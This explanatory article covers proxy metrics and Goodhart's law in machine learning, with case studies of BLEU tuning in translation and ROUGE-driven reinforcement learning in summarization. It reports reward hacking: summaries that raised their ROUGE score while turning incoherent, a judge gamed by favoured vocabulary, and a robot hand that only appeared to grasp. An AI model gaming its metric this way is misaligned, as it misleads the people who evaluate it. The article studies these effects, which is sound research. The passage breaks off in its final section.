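# What happened when machine learning optimized weak proxy metrics for underspecified goals

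## Goals, proxy metrics and optimization pressure

In machine learning, a proxy metric is a number that a computer can calculate and that stands in for the intended quality, which is what people want from a system but cannot calculate. Translation researchers, for example, have long counted the words and phrases that a machine's translation shares with a human one, because no program could compute directly whether a translation was good. Companies that run recommendation feeds count clicks and minutes watched, and developers of coding assistants count passed tests. The intended qualities in these cases are a faithful translation, a feed worth reading, and software that works. Training and selection push the proxy metric up, but whether the intended quality rises with it has varied a good deal from case to case.

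People also replace goals with numbers outside computing. A health insurer wants healthier members, but that goal is underspecified because nobody has defined, precisely enough to compute, how to weigh better sleep against lower blood pressure or over how many years. A bonus scheme needs something a device can record. According to the American Hospital Association's *Will Employees Become Fitter and Share Wearable Device Data for $1,000 a Year?*, members of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare could earn up to 1,000 dollars a year for, among other activities, walking 5,000 or more steps a day, being active for 15 minutes a day and tracking their sleep for 14 nights.

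Most of these items are sensible guesses at what goes with good health. But the bonus depends on recorded activity, so a member who gardens all day without wearing the device earns nothing for it. A member might also earn the bonus without exercising, by attaching the device to a dog. The list also includes choosing paperless billing, which has no obvious bearing on health. Once a goal has become a list of recordable items, it is easy to add items that serve other purposes.

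None of this shows that the scheme fails. Inactive people who start walking probably do become healthier, and a proxy metric can be wrong in ways that do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a metric that adds the same constant to the true quality of every output. Every value is wrong, but the metric still ranks all the outputs correctly, and the ranking is what matters. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to rank the outputs as the true objective would.

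### Why general methods need a number

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case for methods that optimize a numerical score. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He thought search and learning were the two techniques that could use almost any amount of computation. His examples were chess, where deep search defeated the world champion in 1997; Go, where programs learned by playing against themselves; speech recognition, where statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision.

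Search and learning both need a measure to optimize. In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won. In speech recognition, researchers can compare the program's transcript with what the speaker said, and in much of computer vision they can compare its output with a label that a person attached to the picture. Sutton does not discuss fields without an agreed measure, such as translation, summarization and conversation. Researchers in these fields could not apply general methods at scale until they had adopted a proxy metric. Computing power then raises the proxy score as readily as it raises the win rate at chess.

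### Three strengths of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard people select or train a system to raise the proxy metric. It comes, roughly, in three strengths.

The mildest optimization pressure comes from a research field choosing between systems by score. Researchers build systems however they like, run them on a shared test and carry forward the ideas behind the best results. No system learns from the score directly, but the pressure can still increase. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a researcher who tries many settings, or many wordings of a prompt, and reports only the best of K attempts. Part of the reported gain is luck and may not appear in a rerun. The paper predicts that K will grow as competition sharpens and as AI reduces the resources each attempt takes.

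In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers to the same question, a program scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model does not change, so any answer the user sees is one it could have produced without selection. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers is therefore very unlikely to appear at n = 100.

Training directly on the score removes that limit. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Each round starts with the model the previous round produced, so behaviour that the original model almost never showed can become routine.

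This ordering is only a rough guide to how much damage a flawed metric will do. Wahi describes a system in which engineers left the model alone and revised only its written instructions, with an AI judge scoring the results. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision in finding defects, its actual job, did not change. This is a single incident from Wahi's own earlier work, but it illustrates that a small change can be enough to inflate a score when the behaviour the metric wrongly rewards is close to what the model already does.

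### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers often describe the amount of optimization by how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The standard measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the optimized model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than it was under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

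The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, we rank each possible output by u, the share of the starting model's outputs that score below it. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output of rank u by n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n−1)·log u. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so this logarithm averages log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100 the average is about 3.6 nats, which means that a typical winner has become about 37 times more likely. Increasing n to 1,000 adds only another 2.3 nats.

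Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to draw the same output twice in n attempts, as one would expect with long texts. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence in that case never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

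KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n and RL to optimize language models against reward models, which predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the outputs, and also to make them worse. A model can change in ways that don't affect the score, which adds KL divergence without adding optimization pressure. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

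### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had put forward a similar law about social indicators, arguably earlier. Neither version explains why the collapse happens, and there turn out to be several reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four:

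- Regressional: anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it, like a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to extreme cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind grows too strong for the gauge to read correctly.
- Causal: intervening to raise the proxy breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher coaches pupils in test-taking and the scores stop reflecting what they know.
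- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of Indians under British rule who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which also explains why extremal effects are harder to foresee than regressional ones. Extremal effects involve a sharp change in behaviour, and there may be no sign of it in the ordinary range of cases. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the different kinds of effect often occur together.

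### What plain noise does

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy metric equals this quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Proxy scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

We now draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) puts the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws at 5.015. By symmetry, the highest is expected to be half that distance, about 2.51, above the mean. Multiplying by the proxy score's standard deviation, 1.41, gives the selected output an expected proxy score of about 3.5.

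Gao and colleagues prove that in this set-up the expected quality equals the proxy score times the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality. Here the share is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.8. If the noise has variance 3, the standard deviation of the scores is 2 and the share falls to a quarter. The winner then scores about 5.0, but its expected quality is about 1.25.

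| Variance of the noise | Best of 10: proxy score | Best of 10: true quality | Best of 100: proxy score | Best of 100: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 5.02 | 1.25 |

Optimizing the noisiest metric produces the highest proxy score but the least progress toward the actual goal, so someone who saw only the proxy scores would choose the worst metric.

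True quality is still higher at n = 100 than at n = 10 in every row. Expected quality is a fixed positive fraction of the score, so anything that raises the score also raises expected quality, though by less. Because noise of this kind only shrinks the gain, it can't explain overoptimization, in which the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls.

### What can make quality fall

A metric's errors may also not be normally distributed. Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but if a metric occasionally makes enormous mistakes, the highest scores will come mostly from those mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing the metric depends on how often such extreme errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the metric further doesn't help achieve the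 goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which optimization remains useful because extreme quality is more common than extreme error.

Quality can also fall without random noise if the metric has a systematic flaw that only rare outputs trigger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model gives a better answer 49% of the time, a worse one 49% of the time, and an unacceptable one 2% of the time, but the metric scores the unacceptable answer highest. The metric looks sound at first because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the unacceptable one rarely appears.

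The paper works through the example for RL, but arithmetic on the same probabilities shows that best-of-n selection with the same flawed metric first improves results and then ruins them. A single draw yields the better answer 49% of the time. The best of 5 yields it 88% of the time, because the worse answer now usually loses. The rate falls to 82% at n = 10 and 13% at n = 100, because the unacceptable answer wins whenever it is drawn, and 100 draws include it in 87% of cases.

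Gao and colleagues measured rises and falls of this shape with learned rewards and attributed the falls mainly to the extremal effect. In their example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better will keep scoring longer answers higher, well past the point where length helps.

### Three checks on the intended quality

To find out which of these has happened, researchers have to measure the intended quality without the proxy, which nobody can do perfectly. Wahi calls true quality an idealization that researchers approximate with independent tests or expert review, and asks them to state what their independent evaluation measures. In practice, researchers rely mostly on three checks.

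Blind human ratings are the most direct method. People compare outputs without knowing which system produced them or how the metric scored them. The method is limited by the raters' ability to judge. Gao and colleagues warn that raters may choose an output that only appears to do what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

To check whether systems have overfitted a test, researchers collect new examples after the developers have finished their systems, then score the systems again with the same metric. Gains that came from fitting the old test, or from reporting the luckiest of many attempts, will shrink. The check can't reveal a flaw in the metric itself, because a translation metric that doesn't penalize a missing "not" won't penalize it in new sentences either.

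Results in use, such as whether programmers keep the code that an assistant wrote, come closest to what people originally wanted. But they are slow to arrive, they have many other causes, and often only the company that runs the system can see them. For the insurer, the result in use would be its members' illnesses over the following decade or two, which is too long to wait when settling this year's bonus.

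## BLEU and machine translation

Asking people to judge translations is slow and expensive, and a research group that changes its system every day can't wait for a panel to rate each version. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and three colleagues proposed an automatic alternative called BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"). Professional translators first write one or more reference translations of a fixed set of test sentences. A program can then compare any system's output with the references in seconds. Researchers pay the translators only once because they can reuse the references for every system they test.

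Two good translators will choose different words and put phrases in a different order, so a strict word-by-word comparison would penalize good translations. BLEU partly allows for this by counting short runs of matching words anywhere in the sentence and by accepting matches with any of several reference translations.

### How the score is calculated

These short runs are called n-grams, where n is the number of consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, the program calculates a precision p, the share of n-grams in the machine's output that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so an n-gram counts no more often than it appears in a reference. Without clipping, a system could output "the the the the" and get a perfect one-word precision whenever the reference contained "the".

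Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could translate only the words it was sure of. The natural remedy would be to measure how much of the reference the output covers, but this is hard to define when several references word things differently. BLEU has a brevity penalty (BP) instead. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The whole formula is

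BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, so the score is zero if the precision at any length is zero. The score lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

Suppose the only reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday to discuss the budget", which has 11 words. Four possible outputs would score as follows.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
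|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will not meet again on Monday to discuss the budget | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 1 | 73.5 |
| again on Monday to discuss the budget | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.56 | 56.5 |
| the panel is meeting again on Monday to talk about the budget | 7/12 | 4/11 | 2/10 | 1/9 | 1 | 26.2 |
| on Monday the panel will hold another meeting about the budget | 6/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |

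The output containing "not" scores highest, although it means the opposite of the reference. A fragment with no subject scores second highest. Both sentences about a panel are reasonable paraphrases, but one scores 26.2 and the other scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

Single sentences are an unfair test of BLEU, because it was meant for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches across all the sentences before calculating the score, so a good paraphrase with no long matches lowers the score only slightly. The hope is that these penalties affect every system about equally and average out. That is plausible for systems that choose similar wording, but less so for systems that work in different ways.

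### Early agreement with human judges

In early tests, Papineni's group found that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems as human judges did and could tell human translations from machine ones, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn recount in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). Coughlin (2003), at Microsoft Research, compared automatic scores with 124 human evaluations. She found that BLEU closely paralleled the human judgments, even with a single reference translation, as long as the test data stayed the same or the test was large enough.

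Coughlin also suggested that the agreement may arise because judges who lack context or knowledge of the subject fall back on something like counting matching phrases. If so, the human ratings in these comparisons were partly a proxy for translation quality too.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then showed how little BLEU constrains a translation. Their example was a real machine translation of a sentence about a man on his way to a plane. It had 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its adjacent pairs matched a reference translation. Keeping those pairs intact divides the sentence into 8 blocks, which can be rearranged without losing a match. This gives 8! = 40,320 orderings that score at least as well, nearly all of them gibberish. For some longer translations, the number exceeded 10⁷³. Replacing words that match nothing in the references doesn't lower the score either, so "when" and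 "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters".

These examples prove only that a bad translation can get a good score, since no research group was trying to build a system that shuffled its output. How often bad translations score well depends on how people optimize the score.

### From a test to a training target

Most systems of the time were phrase-based. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each phrase in a table learned from translated texts, and assembled the pieces. Every sentence had a huge number of candidate translations, and the system chose the one with the highest weighted sum of about a dozen features, such as how often each phrase was translated that way in the training texts and how plausible the result was as English.

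Researchers had often set a translation system's weights by maximum likelihood, which is only loosely related to the quality of the final translations. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a method for choosing the weights that give the best score on the evaluation metric itself.

The difficulty is that BLEU doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A small adjustment usually leaves every chosen translation as it was, until at some point the system switches to a different candidate for one sentence and the score jumps. Ordinary training methods, which follow a slope, have nothing to follow. Minimum error rate training gets around this in a few steps:

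1. The system translates a set of tuning sentences and keeps a list of its best candidates for each.
2. The program picks one weight to vary. Each candidate's total is then a straight line when plotted against that weight, so the program can calculate exactly where the lines cross and the top candidate changes.
3. BLEU is constant between crossings, so the program calculates it once for each interval and moves the weight into the best one.
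4. It repeats this for other weights, or combinations of weights, and then has the system translate the tuning sentences again with the new settings.

*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) describes the same procedure as tracing the exact "error surface" for each feature. The method became standard, and researchers now trained systems to maximize BLEU, the same metric they reported.

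This applies more optimization pressure than choosing between finished systems, but the pressure is still fairly low. A system with about 15 adjustable weights has little room to learn odd behaviour, though it can learn to produce translations of the wrong length. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) note in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* that training on BLEU without the brevity penalty would probably produce absurdly short translations.

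### Where the rankings broke down

In the 2005 evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. The judges scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference translation's content they conveyed.

Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted seven entries and calculated R², the share of the variation in human scores that BLEU accounts for. With the disputed entry included, R² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Without it, R² rose to 0.87 for adequacy and 0.742 for fluency. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of the Arabic phrases and then edited the result. The other six came from phrase-based systems trained on the same texts, most with weights tuned to BLEU.

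With only seven points, one entry can swing a correlation in either direction. So the same researchers ran their own test on French-to-English translation. They compared Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, with two phrase-based systems, one of which they had trained on only a 64th of the available data so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 sentences from each system. Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score implied.

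Both results fit the idea that BLEU compares similar systems reasonably well but underrates systems that produce good translations in a different way. Researchers tend to drop ideas that don't improve the metric, so this bias can do damage that doesn't show up in any score. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that earlier attempts to use grammar, or to work out which sense of a word was meant, were worth revisiting because BLEU might have missed real improvements.

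Cer and colleagues tested whether a metric that agrees better with human judges also makes a better training target. They tuned the same translation system to several metrics, including TERp, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation and allows for synonyms and paraphrases. Earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. Online workers then compared translations of 200 sentences, with three workers judging each pair.

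For Chinese to English, people preferred the BLEU-tuned system over the TERp-tuned one in 57.5% of cases, a statistically significant difference. For Arabic to English, there was no real difference between those two, but people preferred the BLEU-tuned system in 62% of cases over one tuned to a version of METEOR, another metric that accepts synonyms. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and the closely related NIST metric were still the best choices for training.

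This is probably an extremal effect. Studies of agreement use outputs from existing systems, and tuning moves the system away from those outputs.

### Training neural networks on BLEU

By the mid-2010s, researchers were replacing phrase-based systems with neural networks that produce a translation one word at a time. The standard method was maximum-likelihood training, which teaches the network to predict each word of a reference translation from the correct words before it. When the network translates a new sentence, it has to predict each word from the words it has already produced, including any mistakes. The training also doesn't measure the quality of the whole sentence the network produces.

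In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2016) put BLEU into the training objective. Their method samples up to 100 candidate translations of each training sentence, adds the reference to the set, and gives each candidate a loss equal to minus its BLEU score. It then trains the network to reduce the average loss, weighting each candidate by the probability the network assigns to it.

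In their worked example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average loss of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83. Training this way optimizes the score much more strongly than tuning 15 weights, because it can change every parameter in the network.

In Chinese-to-English translation, minimum risk training raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points over maximum likelihood, from 33.73 to 40.93 on one test set. In a blind comparison of 100 translated sentences, two human evaluators judged about 54% better after minimum risk training, 23% equal and 23% worse. The test was small, but the evaluators gave very similar verdicts.

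The choice of metric again made a large difference. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, a simpler version of TERp for which lower is better, the network's TER improved from 60.85 to 53.83, but its BLEU fell from 30.48 to 30.14 and its score on the NIST metric from 8.26 to 6.02. Training on BLEU improved all three metrics and gave a slightly better TER, 53.48, than training on TER had.

### Google's experiment of 2016

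In the same year, a much larger experiment had a different result. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the neural network that Google built for its translation service and tested it on English-to-French news sentences from WMT, an annual machine translation competition.

Wu and colleagues first trained the network by maximum likelihood on 36 million pairs of sentences, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors, then refined it with RL for about three more days. BLEU is erratic on single sentences, as the zero in the example above shows, so they used a substitute called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is either the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference or the share of the reference's n-grams that match the output, whichever is lower, so a system can't raise it by padding or by leaving things out. RL made a translation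 more probable if its reward beat the average of 15 sampled translations. They also kept a small maximum-likelihood term for stability, and stopped training once BLEU on a separate set of sentences had levelled off.

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a single network from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight training runs. On English to German, it raised the score by about 0.4 on the sentences used for development, but the score on the test sentences fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60.

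For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues built two systems that each combined eight networks, one with RL and one without. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side and scored them from 0 to 6. A score of 2 meant the translation kept some of the meaning but missed significant parts, 4 meant it kept most of the meaning, perhaps with grammatical mistakes, and 6 meant it was perfect.

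| English to French | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The switch from phrase-based to neural translation raised BLEU by 3.35 points and closed about 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. Reinforcement learning then raised BLEU by another 0.81 points, but the human evaluation score fell by 0.02, which is too small a change to be meaningful.

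Wu and colleagues gave three possible explanations. The sample of 500 sentences may have been too small. The gain in BLEU may have been too slight for raters to notice. Or BLEU may not match the quality that raters perceive.

The switch to a neural system raised human ratings by roughly 0.18 points for each BLEU point gained, and at that rate RL should have added about 0.14. If the two systems' ratings for the same sentence typically differ by about one point, the standard error with 500 sentences is about 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have shown up. But BLEU tends to overrate phrase-based systems, so the true quality gain per BLEU point may be smaller when one neural system is compared with another. At half the rate, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement. The result is evidence that the BLEU points gained through RL reflected a smaller improvement for readers than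 the earlier points did, but it can't establish that there was no improvement.

Google's engineers could also adjust how the system searched for its final translation, correcting a bias toward short outputs and penalizing untranslated source words. On the development sentences, these adjustments raised BLEU from 30.3 to as much as 31.4 for a network without RL, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 for one with it. The smaller gain is a hint that RL had already taught the network to cover the whole sentence, which a well-adjusted search could largely achieve without RL.

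This may also explain why the raters in Shen and colleagues' study saw an improvement. The study's starting network was weaker, and in one published example it repeated a word and dropped a phrase. Word overlap is good at detecting such errors. Google's system made fewer of them by the time RL began, so more of its remaining potential BLEU gains may have come from matching the reference's wording.

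Because of this doubt, Wu and colleagues left RL out of their experiments on Google's own data, which had hundreds of times more text than the public data set. Raters again scored 500 sentences for each of six translation directions, this time from Wikipedia and news sites. The neural system closed 58% (English to Chinese) to 87% (English to Spanish) of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. For English to Spanish, the average scores were 4.885 for the phrase-based system, 5.428 for the neural one and 5.504 for human translators.

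Wu and colleagues describe this as a roughly 60% reduction in translation errors, although the raters scored overall quality rather than counting errors. The sentences were also fairly simple and came without context, and Wu and colleagues observed that raters did not always fully understand them. Even so, the improvement was large in all six directions, and Google achieved it without training on BLEU.

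### What a BLEU point is worth

Researchers have commonly treated a gain of about 2 BLEU points as one that people would notice. Data from the 2024 round of WMT suggest that no single threshold works for every language pair. Professional translators marked errors in each system's output, and a fitted curve was used to estimate how likely two systems' error scores were to differ significantly, given the gap between their BLEU scores. For an 80% chance of a significant difference, the gap had to be 5.4 points for English to German and 11 for English to Spanish, but only 1.4 for Japanese to Chinese.

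These thresholds are unreliable. When one system at a time was left out of the fit, the precision of the English-to-Spanish predictions ranged from 0 to 100%. A gap below the threshold may also reflect a real difference that went unconfirmed because too few sentences were annotated.

On the same data, a gap of slightly under 1 BLEU point was enough for 80% confidence that the difference was not due to chance in the choice of test sentences. A paper can therefore report a statistically significant gain in BLEU that would probably make no difference to readers of the translations.

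The best defence of BLEU is that its early users rarely needed such fine distinctions. When systems often dropped or garbled half a sentence, a crude count of matching phrases was enough to tell which of two systems was better. The score was inexpensive to compute, and anyone could reproduce it if they split the text into words in the same way. Researchers also used BLEU to measure progress as they developed neural translation. On the English-to-French test, the scores of published single neural networks rose from 31.5 to 38.95, which Google's system achieved, and human raters confirmed that this system was much better than the phrase-based one.

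BLEU now has a smaller role. In the 2024 round of WMT, metrics learned from human ratings, such as COMET, agreed with professional translators better than BLEU and other measures of word overlap did. BLEU is still useful as a baseline for newer metrics and as a quick check on successive versions of the same system. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended the second use in 2006 and advised against using BLEU to compare systems that work in very different ways.

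## ROUGE and summarization

Summarizing a news article, unlike translating it, requires deciding what to leave out. Two good summaries can therefore differ in content as well as wording, so counting the words they share is a weaker test of quality than it is in translation. Researchers still used word counts because human judges were as slow and expensive for summarization as they were for translation.

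The usual metric has been ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). As *ROUGE* (2004) explains, the program counts the units, such as words and sequences of words, that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. Papers on summarization normally report three versions:

- ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's single words that also occur in the machine's summary.
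- ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of adjacent words.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

These shares measure recall, which a system can raise just by writing more, so when summaries vary in length, researchers usually report F1, which also accounts for the share of the machine's summary that matches the reference. If the machine's summary has c words, the reference has r, and m words match, F1 is 2m/(c + r), usually multiplied by 100.

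Lin (2004), who developed ROUGE, gave the example of a reference that reads "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of the reference's four words and one of its three word pairs, so they tie on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L gives the first output 3/4 and the second 2/4 because only the first has "police" before "the gunman". Many papers also strip word endings before counting, so "kill" matches "killed" and "the gunman kill police" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score despite reversing who killed whom.

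ROUGE doesn't use the article being summarized, so it can't detect a false statement that uses the reference's words. It measures readability only indirectly, through matching word pairs and word order. With a single reference, a summary also loses points for including any fact that the reference's writer left out, however important.

### Copying the first three sentences

Much of the research used the CNN/Daily Mail data set, which has about 287,000 articles for training and 11,490 for testing. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published with their articles. The simplest baseline, called lead-3, copies an article's first three sentences. On one version of the data, lead-3 had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2, while a 2016 neural network that wrote its own sentences scored only 35.46.

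News articles tend to give the main facts first, and the highlights reflect this. The highlights also reuse much of the article's wording, as Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) observed in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, so a system that paraphrases loses matches it would have gained by copying. On another version of the data, Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, passed the first three sentences through a network trained to condense sentences, and ROUGE-1 fell from 40.34 to 37.37. Clumsy rewriting may explain some of that loss, but even a skilled editor would lose matches by changing words.

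Lead-3 is also a reasonable summary. Its sentences are grammatical and come straight from the article, so a system that beats it on ROUGE may still be worse for a reader.

### Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network first by maximum likelihood to predict the words of the highlights, then by RL with ROUGE-L as the reward. In the RL stage, the network generates two summaries of each training article. For the first, it picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has assigned. For the second, it always takes the most probable word. The method is called self-critical because the first summary is compared with another of the network's own summaries. Training makes the first summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score is higher than the second's and less probable if it is lower,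 in proportion to the gap.

Paulus and colleagues expected that a network could game ROUGE in this way, so they also trained one on a mixed loss:

mixed loss = γ × RL loss + (1 − γ) × maximum-likelihood loss

They set γ to 0.9984. The two losses differ greatly in size, so this doesn't mean that predicting the journalists' words hardly counted.

The human evaluation used 100 test articles. Five online workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The workers didn't know which system had produced which summary.

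| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with RL alone produced the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries. In one published example, the article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The RL summary begins with two good sentences and then becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It also wrongly places Button ahead of a rival in the race he missed. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50, compared with 41.58 for the maximum-likelihood summary of the same article.

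The formula for F1 helps explain the fragments. Adding a word to a summary raises 2m/(c + r), on average, if the word's chance of matching is more than half the current score. At a score of 40, adding any word with a better than 20% chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not the word belongs to a sentence. A name from the article or a common word such as "the" could easily exceed that threshold. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence.

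The mixed loss kept only about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L, but its summaries were rated highest. They scored about 0.3 points above the maximum-likelihood summaries on both scales, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference. The 2.6-point fall in readability under RL alone is much harder to attribute to chance. Google had also kept a small maximum-likelihood term when it used RL to improve its translation network, and human ratings of the translations stayed level.

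### Letting the reward choose only the sentences

Chen and Bansal kept ROUGE as the reward but used it to train only one of their system's two networks. An extractor picks sentences from the article, and a rewriter condenses each one. They trained both by maximum likelihood, then froze the rewriter and trained the extractor with RL. The extractor's reward for each sentence was the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten version against the matching sentence of the reference. It also learned when to stop, because surplus sentences received no reward and stopping received the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary.

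This design prevents the kind of damage Paulus and colleagues found. The network that writes the words is never trained on the reward, so it can't learn to raise its score with stray names and prepositions. As with best-of-n selection, RL can only choose among outputs the system could already produce, and the worst it can do is pick the wrong sentences. Withholding the reward for surplus sentences also removes much of the incentive to pad.

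The restriction probably also limited the gain. RL raised ROUGE-1 by 1.2 points on the version of the data that Paulus and colleagues used, compared with 2.9 points in their experiment. With a further step that removed repeated phrases, the system scored 40.88 on the original text, just above lead-3's 40.34.

Human raters slightly preferred the resulting summaries to those of a leading network from the previous year that had not used RL. Three people judged each of 100 pairs. On relevance, they chose the new system 137 times and the old one 120 times, with 43 ties. On readability, the count was 133 to 128. If the raters had no real preference, a relevance gap this large would still occur about 30% of the time. The two systems also differed in many ways besides RL. The study is therefore better evidence that RL on ROUGE need not harm the writing than that it improves summaries.

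### Question answering as a reward

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) changed the reward instead of limiting what the reward could change. It started from the idea that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. A program makes each question by hiding a name in a sentence of the article, and a question-answering model then reads the summary and tries to supply the missing name. The paper used two scores that don't need a reference summary. One measures how closely the model's answer matches the hidden name, and the other measures how much probability the model gave that name.

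Scialom and colleagues checked these scores against the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. The probability score's correlations were higher but still weak, at 0.33 and 0.31. They then combined ROUGE-L with both new scores, once with equal weights and once with weights fitted to the human ratings, and used each combination as a reward. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles.

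| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood only) | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combination, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combination, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

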